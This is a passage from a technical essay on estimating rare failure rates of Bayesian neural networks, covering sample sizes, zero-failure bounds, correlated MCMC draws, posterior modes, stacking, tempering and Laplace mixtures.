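| 99% fail once in a million inputs, 1% once in a hundred | 990,000 | 9,700 |
| 1 network in 10,000 always fails, the others never do | 1 million | 1 million |

In the last row, the first input already reveals everything about a network, so further inputs are wasted.

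If one draw costs as much as $c$ tests, the cheapest way to reach a given error is to test each network on

$$m = \sqrt{c \cdot \frac{\mathbb{E}_w[r(w)(1-r(w))]}{\mathrm{Var}_w[r(w)]}}$$

inputs. Each HMC draw in the CIFAR-10 run by Izmailov and colleagues took gradients on about 2.9 billion images. If a gradient costs about as much as a test, the 99%/1% posterior calls for some 540,000 inputs per network, at which point practically all of the remaining error comes from the weights.

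The variance formula holds only if each network is tested on fresh inputs. Reusing one test set for all of them adds a term, $\mathrm{Var}_x[q(x)]/m$, which drawing more networks does not reduce. If all the networks fail on the same 1 input in 10,000, a shared set of 10,000 inputs has a 37% chance of containing no such input, in which case every network passes.

For ordinary errors, networks trained in the same way differ very little in their true failure rates. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, trained an image classifier 60,000 times on CIFAR-10, changing only the random seed. The accuracies measured on the 10,000 test images had a standard deviation of about 0.15 percentage points. Jordan estimated that the true error rates had 20 times less variance, which gives a standard deviation of about 0.03 points. Most of the measured differences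 between networks were therefore due to chance in which images were in the test set.

Errors on different images were almost independent. For one pair of images, 36.2% of networks got the first right and 60.7% got the second right. If the errors were independent, 21.97% would get both right, and 21.83% did. $\mathrm{Var}_w[r(w)]$ equals the covariance between failures on two randomly chosen inputs, so if rare failures were as independent as these errors, a handful of networks would be enough to estimate $R$.

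There are reasons to doubt that they are. Jordan's networks came from repeated training, not from a posterior, and they misclassified more than 5% of the images. Jordan also found large true differences between networks when the test images came from a different distribution than the training images. That is closer to a dangerous failure on unfamiliar inputs, where one failure may well indicate that the same network has many others.

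### A million draws for one failure in 10,000

Suppose each draw has a yes-or-no outcome that occurs with probability $p$. The outcome could be that the drawn network is of some dangerous kind, or that it fails on a single fresh input. One such outcome has variance $p(1-p)$, so the average of $n$ independent ones has standard error $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. Dividing by $p$ gives the relative error:

$$\text{relative error} = \sqrt{\frac{1-p}{np}}$$

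For $p = 10^{-4}$ and a relative error of 10%, $n$ is 999,900, or about a million. When $p$ is small, the numerator is practically 1, so the relative error depends only on $np$, the expected number of failures. A 10% error therefore requires about 100 expected failures, however small $p$ is. If the 720 samples from the CIFAR-10 run were independent, using them to estimate a probability of 1 in 10,000 would give a relative error of about 370%.

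With a standard error of 10%, the estimate still has roughly a one in three chance of being off by more than 10%. A firm guarantee takes more draws. Jegourel, Sun and Dong (2018), in *On the Sequential Massart Algorithm for Statistical Model Checking*, tested a procedure that guarantees a relative error below 10% with 95% confidence. At a true probability of 1 in 1,000, it needed about 790,000 draws on average, eight times what the formula above gives for a 10% standard error.

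Other fields have the same problem. In *An energy-based model approach to rare event probability estimation*, Friedli, Ginsbourger and colleagues (2023) consider the probability that a quantity such as soil contamination exceeds a critical level, given a posterior over unknown physical properties. They write that ordinary averaging over posterior samples would typically require "overwhelmingly large sample sizes", which is why engineers use importance sampling and splitting, methods that direct sampling towards failures.

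### When no draw fails

When failures are rare, the most likely number of failures in a small sample is zero. The textbook 95% interval, the estimate plus or minus 1.96 estimated standard errors, is useless in that case because the estimated standard error, $\sqrt{\hat p(1-\hat p)/n}$, is also zero and the interval contains only zero.

Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues (2024), in *Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards*, call a method sound if its intervals contain the true value with at least the stated probability. They tested the textbook interval, using 500 draws at a time, on an average that depended on an outcome with probability 1 in 1,000. The nominal 95% intervals contained the true mean only about 39% of the time, which is also the chance that 500 draws include the rare outcome at least once.

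A sound bound comes from asking which values of $p$ make a clean result unlikely. The chance of no failures in $n$ independent draws is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this equal to 5% gives the largest $p$ that the data do not rule out at 95% confidence:

$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The 3 in the formula is the natural logarithm of 20, rounded. For 720 independent draws without a failure, the bound is 0.42%, and lowering it to 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 such draws. The formula is a special case of the Clopper-Pearson interval, which Budde and colleagues recommend for estimating probabilities. The usual two-sided version splits the 5% error allowance into 2.5% on each side, which raises the bound for 720 draws to 0.51%.

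It is easy to misapply this bound when each network faces many inputs. If 720 networks each pass a million tests, there are 720 million clean tests, and $3/n$ with that $n$ would give about 4 in a billion. But the tests are not independent, since a million of them share each network. Suppose instead that every drawn network has a failure rate of at most $t$. The clean sample of 720 then shows, at 95% confidence, that at most 0.42% of the posterior has a failure rate above $t$. Those unseen networks might fail on every input, so the bound on $R$ is

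$$R \leq t + 0.42\%$$

More testing can push $t$ towards zero, but only more networks can reduce the 0.42%.

### Correlated draws

Successive networks from a Markov chain resemble each other, so 720 of them carry less information than 720 independent draws. The effective sample size expresses the loss. For any quantity $g(w)$ that one can compute from a network, let $\rho_t$ be the correlation between its values $t$ draws apart. The usual formula, which appears in *Bayesian Inference with Latent Hamiltonian Neural Networks* (2022), is

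$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + 2\sum_{t=1}^{\infty} \rho_t}$$

An average over the $n$ correlated draws is about as accurate as an average over $n_{\text{eff}}$ independent draws. If neighbouring draws have a correlation of 0.82 and the correlation falls by that factor with each further step, the denominator is about 10, so 720 draws are equivalent to about 72 independent ones. The zero-failure bound then rises from 0.42% to about 4%. Software has to estimate the correlations from the chain, and the estimates at long distances are mostly noise. The software used in *Function-Space MCMC for Bayesian Wide Neural Networks* (2024) therefore cuts off the sum at the first negative value.

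A chain's effective sample size depends on $g$, because $\rho_t$ does. One quantity may fluctuate quickly while another, computed from the same networks, barely changes over thousands of draws. Vehtari, Gelman and colleagues (2019), in *Rank-normalization, folding, and localization*, note that a chain may cover the centre of a distribution well and its tails badly, and they propose a separate effective sample size for extreme quantiles. They also recommend at least 400 effective draws, which they find is typically enough for a stable estimate of the standard error. That is far too few for rare failures, because seeing no failures in 400 effective draws only bounds the failure rate below about 0.75%.

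Whether a network is bad can be one of the slowest quantities to mix. Suppose 1% of the posterior consists of bad networks, in a region that the chain enters about once in 10,000 draws and stays in for 100 draws on average. For this yes-or-no quantity, the formula gives an effective sample size of $n/197$, so 10,000 draws are worth about 51 independent draws. The average training loss might mix well over the same draws, with an effective sample size in the thousands.

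There is also about a 36% chance that the 10,000 draws contain no bad network. The quantity is then 0 at every draw, so its correlations are undefined and the user cannot compute its effective sample size. Using the effective sample size for the training loss instead, or $n = 10{,}000$, would give a zero-failure bound of around 0.03% to 0.1%, when the true share is 1%.

An effective sample size can be far too high if the chain has not visited the whole posterior. *Quasi-Reliable Estimates of Effective Sample Size* (2017) gives an example with a network that has a single hidden unit. About 100 samples were enough according to the effective sample size of one prediction, but the chain had explored only one of the posterior's modes. *Challenges in Markov chain Monte Carlo for Bayesian neural networks* (2019) reports a more extreme case. Ten HMC chains on a small classification problem had a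 combined effective sample size of 25,448, but a statistic that should be close to 1 when the chains agree was 13.87. On another data set, the same statistic was 1.0001 and the effective sample size was only 718.

### Verifying each drawn network

Testing on random inputs is not the only way to judge a drawn network. Cardelli, Kwiatkowska and colleagues (2019), in *Statistical Guarantees for the Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks*, start from a test image $x^*$ and a set $T$ of inputs, such as all images that differ from $x^*$ by at most a certain amount. They estimate the probability $p$ that a drawn network misbehaves somewhere in $T$. In one version, misbehaving means that the output probabilities move by more than a set amount, and in the other it means that the predicted class changes. The procedure is:

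1. Draw a network from the posterior, or from an approximation to it.
2. Check whether the network misbehaves anywhere in $T$, and record a yes or a no.
3. Work out how many draws the required accuracy takes, given the results so far.
4. Stop if there are enough draws, and report the share of yeses. Otherwise go back to the first step.

If step 2 covers every point of $T$, the only sampling error comes from sampling networks. As with probabilistic safety, $p$ is then an upper bound on $R$ for inputs that come from $T$, if the same misbehaviour counts as failure. Cardelli and colleagues used a verification algorithm that computes the range of a network's outputs over $T$, but it was so slow that they restricted $T$ to a small part of each image. In other experiments they used standard attacks, which follow the network's gradient to search for a bad input. An attack can miss a bad input, so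 the share of networks it defeats may be lower than $p$.

The stopping rule uses two bounds. Let $\theta$ be the largest acceptable error and $\delta$ the acceptable chance of exceeding it. The first, which Cardelli and colleagues call the Chernoff bound, requires

$$n > \frac{1}{2\theta^2}\log\frac{2}{\delta}$$

draws, whatever the value of $p$. The second, the Massart bound, exploits the fact that a share near 0 or 1 varies less from sample to sample than one near a half. It needs some idea of $p$, so the procedure sets aside a part $\alpha$ of the error chance $\delta$ to compute a confidence interval for $p$. If the interval's upper end $b$ is below a half, the requirement is

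$$n > \frac{2}{9\theta^2}\log\left(\frac{2}{\delta-\alpha}\right)(3b+\theta)\left(3(1-b)-\theta\right)$$

Cardelli and colleagues used the smaller of the two numbers, with $\theta = \delta = 0.075$ and $\alpha = 0.05$. The second row below shows the result of the same formulas for a much smaller error, with $\alpha = 0.001$.

| Largest error $\theta$ | Error chance $\delta$ | Upper end $b$ | Chernoff | Massart |
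|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.075 | 7.5% | 0.1 | 292 | 171 |
| 0.0001 | 5% | 0.0001 | 184 million | about 99,000 |

The reduction in draws is large, but an error of 1 in 10,000 is too large to be useful when $p$ is itself 1 in 10,000, because an estimate of zero would fall within it. In simulations with $p = 0.005$ and $\theta = 0.01$, Jegourel and colleagues, who proposed this stopping rule, counted all 200 runs as correct, even though some returned an estimate of zero. Their statement of Massart's theorem also requires $\theta$ to be smaller than $p$. Measuring a $p$ of 1 in 10,000 to within 10% requires $\theta = 10^{-5}$, which takes about 7.7 million draws under the Massart bound and over 18 billion under the Chernoff bound.

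Stopping early is also risky because a rule that checks the interval after every draw and stops once it looks narrow enough tends to stop when the sample happens to contain unusually few failures. Budde and colleagues show that such rules are unsound in general. They accept the Massart method as a two-step procedure, in which a first batch of draws gives a rough interval, the interval determines the sample size, and the user then draws that many. Cardelli and colleagues recompute the interval after each draw, so fixing the sample size after a first batch would be safer.

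The first experiments used MNIST images of handwritten ones and sevens and a network with 512 hidden units. Cardelli and colleagues approximated the posterior with HMC, variational inference, and Monte Carlo dropout, which switches off random units and treats each resulting network as a draw. As they enlarged $T$ or tightened the limit on output changes, the share of robust networks fell gradually under HMC, less markedly under variational inference, and almost straight from 1 to 0 under dropout. The dropout networks behaved almost identically to one another, although all three methods had similar accuracy.

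They then attacked networks trained on all ten digits, using 50 test images. They also attacked a network with about 4.3 million weights that distinguished two kinds of German traffic sign. Against strong attacks on the digits, the HMC networks were more robust than the others. On the traffic signs, the HMC networks were the most robust in every test, though sometimes less accurate. Estimating the robustness for one digit image took 120 seconds on average.

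At most one of the three approximations can be exactly right, and where their answers differ by more than 0.15, at least one is more than 0.075 from the posterior's true value. Yet all three have the same guarantee, which is that the estimate is probably close to the share of bad networks in the distribution the draws came from. A sampler that never produces bad networks will therefore give an estimate of zero with a small stated error, even if the posterior contains some.

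The guarantee also assumes independent draws, and the HMC settings make that doubtful. Each HMC iteration took five leapfrog steps of size 0.01. The prior for the fully connected layers had a standard deviation of 1. For a weight whose posterior is that wide, the quarter-swing rule gives about 157 steps, and with five steps the correlation between neighbouring draws is $\cos(0.05) \approx 0.999$. Unless the posterior is much narrower than the prior or the draws used were far apart in the chain, 292 draws would give little more information about a weight in those layers than one independent draw.

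Drawing even the 99,000 samples in the table is impractical with careful HMC on a larger network. At the CIFAR-10 run's rate of about one sample an hour, a single chain would take more than 11 years.

### Averaging probabilities instead of counting failures

A classifier normally ends in a softmax, which turns its raw outputs into probabilities for the possible labels. So instead of counting wrong labels, one could average the probability that each network gives to the wrong label. This may not estimate the failure rate $R$ if the system always picks the most probable label. A network that gives 30% to the wrong label on every input would then never fail, but its average would be 30%. If the system instead picks its label at random according to the softmax, both methods estimate the same $R$, and averaging probabilities removes the noise from the random pick.

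Using the network's output probabilities instead of counting failures can make the estimate for one network much more precise. Counting failures on 10,000 inputs gives almost no information about a failure rate of one in a million, but if the network gives the wrong label a probability near one in a million on every input, a few inputs are enough to estimate the rate. This reduces only the second term of the variance formula, not the first, which comes from differences between networks.

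The number of networks we need to average depends on how widely their failure rates vary. Suppose the logarithms of the failure rates follow a bell curve. The table shows the effect of widening the curve, assuming we measure each network's failure rate exactly.

| One standard deviation changes the failure rate by a factor of | Share of networks that supply half of $R$ | Networks needed for a 10% error |
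|---|---|---|
| 2.7 | 16% | 170 |
| 7.4 | 2.3% | 5,400 |
| 20 | 0.13% | 810,000 |

When $R$ is 1 in 10,000, counting failures with one input per network takes a million draws. Averaging probabilities takes far fewer in the first row but hardly helps in the last. In the last row, for the same $R$, the median network fails about once in 900,000 inputs, and half of the average comes from about one network in 740. A sample of 720 networks has a 38% chance of including none of these. The failure probabilities in the sample would then be fairly similar, and the estimated standard error would be much too small.

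A user who has seen only the sample can't tell which row applies, so a guarantee has to cover the worst case. The Chernoff bound also holds for averages of numbers between 0 and 1, where it is called Hoeffding's inequality, and it requires the same number of draws. Budde and colleagues recommend a different bound for averages, the Dvoretzky-Kiefer-Wolfowitz inequality, which gives intervals at best half as wide. For 720 networks that all have failure rates near zero, it guarantees only that $R$ is below about 5%, at 95% confidence. Counting the networks whose failure rates exceed a threshold gives a tighter bound from the same measurements. If none of the 720 has a failure rate above one in a million, the zero-failure bound limits $R$ to about 0.42%.

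## When the posterior has many modes

The sample sizes worked out so far are valid only if every network is a fair draw from the whole posterior. But a neural network's posterior has many modes, and a chain that starts in one of them may never leave. Most of these modes are harmless duplicates of one another, but some contain networks that behave differently. The estimate of $R$ then depends on which modes the chains reached and how much weight each one gets.

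### Copies of the same function

A hidden unit adds up its weighted inputs, applies an activation function to the sum, and sends the result on through its outgoing weights. If two units in the same layer swap places and take all their weights with them, the network computes exactly the same function as before. With the S-shaped activation function tanh, reversing the sign of every weight into and out of a unit changes nothing either, because $\tanh(-z) = -\tanh(z)$. A layer of 16 tanh units has $16!$ orderings and $2^{16}$ patterns of signs, so

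$$16! \times 2^{16} \approx 1.4 \times 10^{18}$$

weight settings compute the same function. Wiese, Wimmer and colleagues, in *Towards Efficient MCMC Sampling in Bayesian Neural Networks by Exploiting Symmetry*, put the number for 128 units at $1.31 \times 10^{254}$.

All these copies have the same likelihood, and the usual bell-curve prior gives them the same prior density too. If $S$ contains one copy of each network and $K$ is the number of copies, then

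$$R = \int r(w)\, p(w \mid \text{data})\, dw = K \int_S r(w)\, p(w \mid \text{data})\, dw$$

up to a negligible set of networks that coincide with some of their own copies. Wiese and colleagues proved the same identity for the average prediction. It doesn't matter which copy a chain is in, or whether different chains are in different copies, since $r(w)$ is the same in all of them.

Networks with ReLU units, which pass positive sums through and replace negative ones with zero, have another symmetry. Multiplying a unit's incoming weights by any positive number and dividing its outgoing weights by the same number leaves the network's function unchanged. This produces continuous ridges instead of separate copies. The prior varies along a ridge because a bell curve favours balanced weights. Even so, Laurent, Aldea and Franchi (2023), in *A Symmetry-Aware Exploration of Bayesian Neural Network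 Posteriors*, found that small networks trained with a penalty on large weights never reached their most balanced version.

Modes that compute different functions can affect $R$ only if their failure rates differ. Nobody knows how many such modes a typical network has. Wiese and colleagues think a small number is a reasonable assumption, because methods that explore only a few regions of the posterior predict well. Evidence from Laurent and colleagues, who compared pairs among 1,000 separately trained ResNet-18 image classifiers, pointed the other way. The amount of disagreement hardly varied from pair to pair, so none of the pairs were near-duplicates, as many would have been if the networks had come from a handful of tight functional modes. But a single broad region of varied functions would also explain the result, so it doesn't establish that there are many separate modes.

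They also found no significant correlation between how much two networks disagreed on familiar images and how much they disagreed on images of an unfamiliar kind. This finding may matter more for rare failures.

### Ten chains and one failing mode

Suppose that 1 part in 1,000 of the posterior lies in a mode whose networks fail on one input in ten, and that no other networks fail. $R$ is then 1 in 10,000. Ten chains start independently, and each settles in one mode, with probability equal to the mode's share of the posterior, and stays there. The probability that all ten miss the failing mode is

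$$0.999^{10} \approx 0.990$$

so 99% of the time the estimate of $R$ is zero. In nearly all the remaining cases exactly one chain lands in the failing mode. Giving the chains equal weight then assigns 10% of the posterior to that mode, and the estimate of $R$ is 1%, a hundred times too high.

Running the chains for longer doesn't help. Ten chains with 1,000 networks each yield 10,000 networks but only ten independent samples of which mode a chain ends up in. If all ten chains are clean, the zero-failure bound on the failing mode's share of the posterior is 26%. Lowering that bound to 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 clean chains, and measuring a share of 1 in 1,000 to within 10% takes about 100,000.

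The analysis so far assumes that chains settle in each mode in proportion to its posterior mass. This is optimistic, because in practice a chain usually ends up in whichever mode is easy to reach from its starting point. If a chain ends up in the failing mode with probability $a$, the equally weighted average over chains converges to $a$ as the number of chains grows, whatever the mode's true share of the posterior mass. The table keeps the true share at 1 in 1,000.

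| Chance that a chain settles in the failing mode | Chance that ten chains all miss it | Share assigned to it by very many chains | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.99% | 1 in 100,000 | 100 times too low |
| 1 in 1,000 | 99.0% | 1 in 1,000 | none |
| 1 in 20 | 59.9% | 1 in 20 | 50 times too high |

Adding chains narrows the confidence interval around the wrong value. In the last row, 100,000 chains would give a share of 5% with a standard error of about 0.07%.

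Yao, Vehtari and Gelman (2020) give a small example in *Stacking for Non-mixing Bayesian Computations*. They drew 30 numbers from a mixture of two bell curves, with two thirds of the probability centred on 5 and one third on −5. Then they fitted a model with the two proportions fixed at their true values and the two centres unknown. Its posterior has a second mode with the centres swapped. If the numbers split 20 to 10, as the proportions suggest, the likelihood in the wrong mode is lower by a factor of $2^{10}$. The two modes are equally wide, so the wrong one holds about 1 part in 1,000 of the posterior. They ran eight chains, and four got stuck in the wrong mode.

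Neural networks can be even more sensitive to where the chains start. *Connecting the Dots* (Sommer, Wimmer and colleagues, 2024) ran the No-U-Turn Sampler from random starting points on small regression problems. On some of the data sets, practically no chain for a network with three layers of 32 ReLU units predicted better than a straight-line fit. Lengthening the warm-up, up to 100,000 steps, hardly ever helped. The chains had got stuck almost at once in regions where many units were inactive.

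Starting each chain from a trained network fixed this, and later samplers such as MILE also start that way. But the chance of reaching a mode then depends on how often ordinary training ends there, so the chains will rarely reach the failing mode if training rarely does, even if the mode's mass is large.

### Mass is density times volume

A mode's mass is its share of the posterior probability, which is roughly its typical density multiplied by its volume. The training loss reflects only the density. Suppose two modes have equally high peaks but one is 10% narrower in every direction. With a single weight, the narrower mode has 90% of the other's mass. With 100 weights, it has $0.9^{100}$, or about 1/38,000, of the other's mass.

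If a mode has the shape of a bell curve, its volume follows from the curvature at the peak. Egéa, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-modal Laplace based sampling*, use this to weight modes against each other. The mass of mode $k$ is approximately proportional to

$$e^{-n I(w_k)} \times \left(\frac{2\pi}{n}\right)^{d/2} \frac{1}{\sqrt{\det H_k}}$$

where $n$ is the number of training examples and $d$ the number of weights. $I(w_k)$ is the average loss at the best weights in the mode, including a small contribution from the prior, and $H_k$ is the matrix of curvatures there. The exponential is the density and the rest is the volume. The width in each direction shrinks as $1/\sqrt{n}$, so the volume shrinks as $n^{-d/2}$.

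Few neural networks have modes of this shape, because many changes to the weights barely alter the function. Singular learning theory, which Sumio Watanabe developed for such cases, gives the mass of a region as approximately

$$C\, e^{-nL}\, n^{-\lambda}$$

Here $L$ is the average loss per training example at the best weights in the region, and $C$ does not depend on $n$. For small $\varepsilon$, the volume of weights whose loss is within $\varepsilon$ of the best is roughly proportional to $\varepsilon^{\lambda}$, where $\lambda$ is called the learning coefficient. With $n$ examples, the posterior concentrates on weights whose loss is within about $1/n$ of the best, which gives the factor $n^{-\lambda}$. For a bell-shaped mode, $\lambda$ equals $d/2$, and flat directions make it smaller.

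Take two regions with the same $L$ and the same $C$, whose learning coefficients differ by 10. With 50,000 training examples, the ratio of their masses is

$$50{,}000^{10} \approx 10^{47}$$

The region with the smaller $\lambda$ has practically all the mass, although networks from both regions fit the data equally well. If the best networks in that region had a loss only 0.0022 higher per example, the factor $e^{-nL}$ would make the two masses about equal.

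The formula is asymptotic and describes a fixed network in the limit of infinite data, so 50,000 examples may not be enough for it to be accurate when the network has more weights than training examples. It also omits a power of $\log n$, and $C$ can differ between regions. Even an exact formula would be hard to apply to a rare mode, because the estimated mass is sensitive to small errors in $\lambda$. If two regions have equal losses but one has a $\lambda$ larger by 0.64, that region has a thousandth of the other's mass, and an error of 0.1 in $\lambda$ changes the estimate by a factor of about three.

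### Paths between modes

If chains could move freely between modes, they would visit each one in proportion to its mass, and their starting points would stop mattering. This may be possible, because research on ordinary training has found that separately trained networks are often connected by paths through weight space along which the loss stays low. Di Carlo, Goddard and Schwab (2025), in *Entropic Confinement and Mode Connectivity in Overparameterized Neural Networks*, tested whether a network would travel along such a path.

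Di Carlo and colleagues trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10 from different random starts. They then used an algorithm that links two trained networks through a chain of intermediate ones, as if neighbors were joined by springs, and lowers the loss along the chain. The loss on these paths was often lower than at the ends, but the curvature rose sharply away from the ends. When they placed a network partway along a path and continued training it, while repeatedly moving it back onto the path, it drifted to the nearer end, even where the loss increased in that direction. Smaller batches and larger learning rates, both of which make training noisier, sped up the drift.

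The reason is again volume. Picture a valley with a level floor that runs in the direction $y$ and walls of height $\tfrac{1}{2} g(y) x^2$. The posterior probability at position $y$, added up across the valley, is

$$p(y) \propto \int e^{-g(y) x^2/2}\, dx \propto \frac{1}{\sqrt{g(y)}}$$

so the narrow stretches of the valley are improbable although the floor is no higher there. If the curvature doubles in 100 directions at once, the probability falls by a factor of $2^{50}$, or about $10^{15}$. Di Carlo and colleagues call this an entropic barrier.

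Their experiments concern the noise of ordinary training, which differs from the random motion of an MCMC sampler. They point out that many low-loss paths exist and that their algorithm may favour some kinds over others. The wider posterior could have easier routes, and the HMC chain that Izmailov and colleagues examined did seem to visit several modes. Still, a low-loss path between modes is not enough to show that a sampler will cross it.

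Pairs of networks that share the early part of their training are easier to connect. After enough shared epochs, the loss stays low even on the straight line between them, although Di Carlo and colleagues still found a rise in curvature there. Chains that start from such pairs probably explore much the same region, so they shouldn't be counted as independent attempts to find a rare mode.

Some barriers only separate copies of similar networks. *Structured Partial Stochasticity in Bayesian Neural Networks* (2024) cites a 2023 study in which Rossi and colleagues independently obtained two variational approximations to the same posterior. After they reordered the hidden units of one to match the other, they could move in a straight line between the two without making the approximation worse. This result is encouraging for average predictions, but it provides little information about any small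 mode that neither approximation contained.

### What extra weights change

Wider networks may have fewer real barriers. Kobialka, Kolb and colleagues (2026), in *On the Interplay of Priors and Overparametrization in Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors*, study networks with more hidden units than the task requires. Their simplest case is a network that multiplies its input by a slope,

$$f(x) = (a_1 b_1 + a_2 b_2 + \dots + a_M b_M)\, x$$

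Suppose a slope of 1 fits the data best. With $M = 1$, this requires $a_1 b_1 = 1$, so the weights are both positive or both negative. To move between these two modes, a chain has to pass through a slope of 0, which fits badly. With $M = 2$, the chain can rotate the pairs $(a_1, a_2)$ and $(b_1, b_2)$ through the same angle, which keeps the slope at 1. Half a turn reverses every sign, so the two sign patterns are connected by a ring instead of being isolated modes.

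Similarly, a ReLU network can split one unit's contribution among several units in any proportions without changing the network's function or prior density, so a spare unit can gradually replace another.

Kobialka and colleagues checked this with unusually large samples, including 10 million networks from 10,000 chains on the airfoil data. Weights in the middle layers had smooth distributions close to the prior, while the distributions in the first and last layers often had several peaks or were sharply concentrated. Sommer and colleagues had found the same pattern in 2024 with a seven-layer network and suggested that chains might only need to cover the few distinct modes in the early layers.

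Kobialka and colleagues also report that the predictive score on test data levelled off after about 10 to 20 chains, and they take this as a sign that a full description of the posterior is within practical reach. That doesn't follow for a rare failing mode. Even if each chain settles in a mode with probability proportional to the mode's mass, 20 chains have a 98% chance of missing a mode with 1/1,000 of the total mass, and the score levels off without it. The smooth distributions are also weaker evidence than they look. Pooling thousands of chains and plotting one or two weights at a time would fill in the gaps even if every chain were stuck in a different place. Rotating a network's weights without changing its function, as in the ring, also doesn't bring a chain any closer to networks that compute something else.

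### How many chains find every mode

Wiese and colleagues derive a bound on the number of chains needed to capture the functional diversity of the posterior, by which they mean visiting every functional mode at least once. Let $\pi_i$ be the probability that a new chain visits mode $i$, and let $G$ be the number of chains it takes to visit them all. With three modes, the expected number is

$$\mathbb{E}[G] = \sum_i \frac{1}{\pi_i} - \sum_{i<j} \frac{1}{\pi_i + \pi_j} + 1$$

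and by Markov's inequality the probability of needing $\rho$ chains or more is at most $\mathbb{E}[G]/\rho$.

For their experiments they assumed probabilities of 0.57, 0.35 and 0.08. The expected number of chains needed is then about 13, and the bound gives 1,274 chains for a probability of about 99%. This is very cautious, since by direct calculation 56 chains would be enough. They took one network from each of the 1,274 chains after 1,024 warm-up steps. On all but one of their data sets, these networks predicted at least as well as both 1,274 draws from one chain and a deep ensemble of ten networks.

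If one chain in 1,000 reaches a mode, the bound requires about 100,000 chains and the direct calculation about 4,600. For both, the user has to supply the number of modes and the probability of reaching each one, which are unknown for a failing mode that nobody suspects. Each $\pi_i$ is the probability that a chain reaches mode $i$, not the mode's posterior mass, so visiting every mode does not determine how much weight each one should get.

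### Weighting chains by stacking

Yao and colleagues propose choosing the weights by how well the combined chains predict. Their method, stacking, runs many chains from scattered starting points, optionally groups the ones that agree, and then finds the weights $v_1, \dots, v_K$ that maximise

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log \sum_{k=1}^{K} v_k\, p_k(y_i \mid y_{-i})$$

where the weights are non-negative and add up to 1. The term $p_k(y_i \mid y_{-i})$ is the probability that chain $k$ would give to training example $i$ if that example had been left out. Instead of running the chains again without each example, Yao and colleagues approximate this by reweighting the draws they already have.

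An advantage of stacking over equal weights is that sending more chains into the same mode does not give that mode more influence. But Yao and colleagues state that the stacking weights are not posterior masses, even with unlimited data. In one of their examples, half the data cluster around 10 and half around −10, and the model allows only one centre. With 100 data points, one of the two posterior modes held all but about one millionth of the mass, yet stacking gave it a weight of 0.52. The stacked mixture predicts new data far better than the exact posterior does, and Yao and colleagues regard this as a benefit when the model is wrong, but the weighting is an error if the goal is to estimate $R$ under the posterior.

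A rare failing mode is especially hard for stacking, because the score depends only on the training examples and the failures may all be on other inputs. If the good and failing networks make identical predictions on the training data, every choice of stacking weights has the same score, so the data cannot determine the failing mode's weight. Yao and colleagues break such ties with a weak prior that pulls each chain's weight towards its share of the effective sample size. If one of ten equally efficient chains is in the failing mode, that mode gets 10% of the weight, the same error as before.

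Small differences on the training data can push the weight to an extreme. Let $p_A$ and $p_B$ be the probabilities that the good and failing groups assign to a left-out training example. Without the extra prior, the failing group gets a weight of exactly zero whenever the average of $p_B/p_A$ over the training examples is below 1, whether its true mass is 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 10. If its networks instead happen to do better on a few examples that the good ones predict badly, its weight can be much larger than its mass. More accurate optimisation doesn't fix this, because the objective doesn't depend on the mass of the failing mode.

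### Tempering

Tempering is meant to make the chains cross between modes, so that the time they spend in each is again proportional to its mass. *From Continuous Dynamics to Practical Gradient-Based Samplers* (2026) describes parallel tempering, which runs several chains at once and raises the target density of chain $k$ to a power $\beta_k$ between 0 and 1. The chain with $\beta = 1$ samples the posterior itself. The others have a posterior temperature, $1/\beta$, above 1 and sample flatter versions of it. When $\beta = 0.1$, a millionfold dip in density becomes a dip by a factor of about 4.

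From time to time, neighbouring chains propose to exchange their networks. *Explore Broadly, Reason Sharply* (2026) gives the general acceptance rule, which for powers of the posterior becomes

$$\min\left\{1,\; \exp\left[(\beta_k - \beta_{k+1})\,(U(w_k) - U(w_{k+1}))\right]\right\}$$

where $U$ is minus the log posterior density. A network found by a flattened chain can pass from neighbour to neighbour until it reaches the chain with $\beta = 1$. The rule preserves every chain's target distribution, so in the long run even a small mode gets its correct share.

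The difficulty is the number of chains. For a bell-shaped posterior with $d$ weights, most exchanges fail if neighbouring values of $\beta$ differ by a fraction of more than about $\sqrt{2/d}$. With 100,000 weights, getting from $\beta = 1$ down to 0.01 takes roughly 1,000 chains. Measuring a mode's share to within 10% also takes about 100 separate visits to that mode by the chain at $\beta = 1$, so a mode with a share of 1 in 1,000 requires very long runs.

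Yao and colleagues doubt that tempering can work for large models, because it needs careful tuning, slows down quickly as the number of dimensions grows, and does not lower entropic barriers. The valley calculation explains the last problem. Raising the density to the power $\beta$ makes the probability at position $y$ proportional to $1/\sqrt{\beta g(y)}$. The factor $\beta$ is the same at every position, so a narrow stretch stays just as improbable relative to a wide one. If Di Carlo and colleagues are right that the barriers between trained networks are entropic, tempering would not help a sampler cross them.

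Tempering only the likelihood, as sequential Monte Carlo does, partly avoids this problem. *Bayesian inference for hidden Markov models under genuine multimodality* (2026) mentions this as a common practice. Near the prior, the data no longer shape the valley, so its narrow stretches disappear. But the chains have to go most of the way to the prior, where the networks hardly fit the data, and unless exchanges are frequent enough, those that return may again settle mostly in regions that are easy to reach.

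### Sampling from a mixture of Laplace approximations

The most direct remedy is to estimate the mass of each mode. Egéa and colleagues find the minima of the loss, fit a bell curve to each one, and weight the curves by the density-times-volume formula. The resulting mixture is easy to sample from. They also use it to propose networks to an importance sampler or an accept-or-reject chain, which corrects for modes that aren't exactly bell-shaped. Unlike stacking, this method targets posterior mass, so it can correctly weight a mode that holds 1 part in 1,000 of the mass if its assumptions hold.

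They prove that the error of the mixture shrinks as $1/\sqrt{n}$. The error here is the Hellinger distance, a measure of the difference between two distributions that can never exceed $\sqrt{2}$. Under their stricter assumptions, the leading term of the bound is

$$\frac{13\, d^{3/2} M}{\sqrt{n}\,\rho^3}$$

where $M$ limits how quickly the curvature changes near each minimum and $\rho^2$ is the smallest curvature in any direction. If $M/\rho^3 = 1$ and $n = 50{,}000$, the bound already exceeds $\sqrt{2}$ for a model with ten weights. It is an upper limit, so the real error may be far smaller, but for a network it guarantees nothing.

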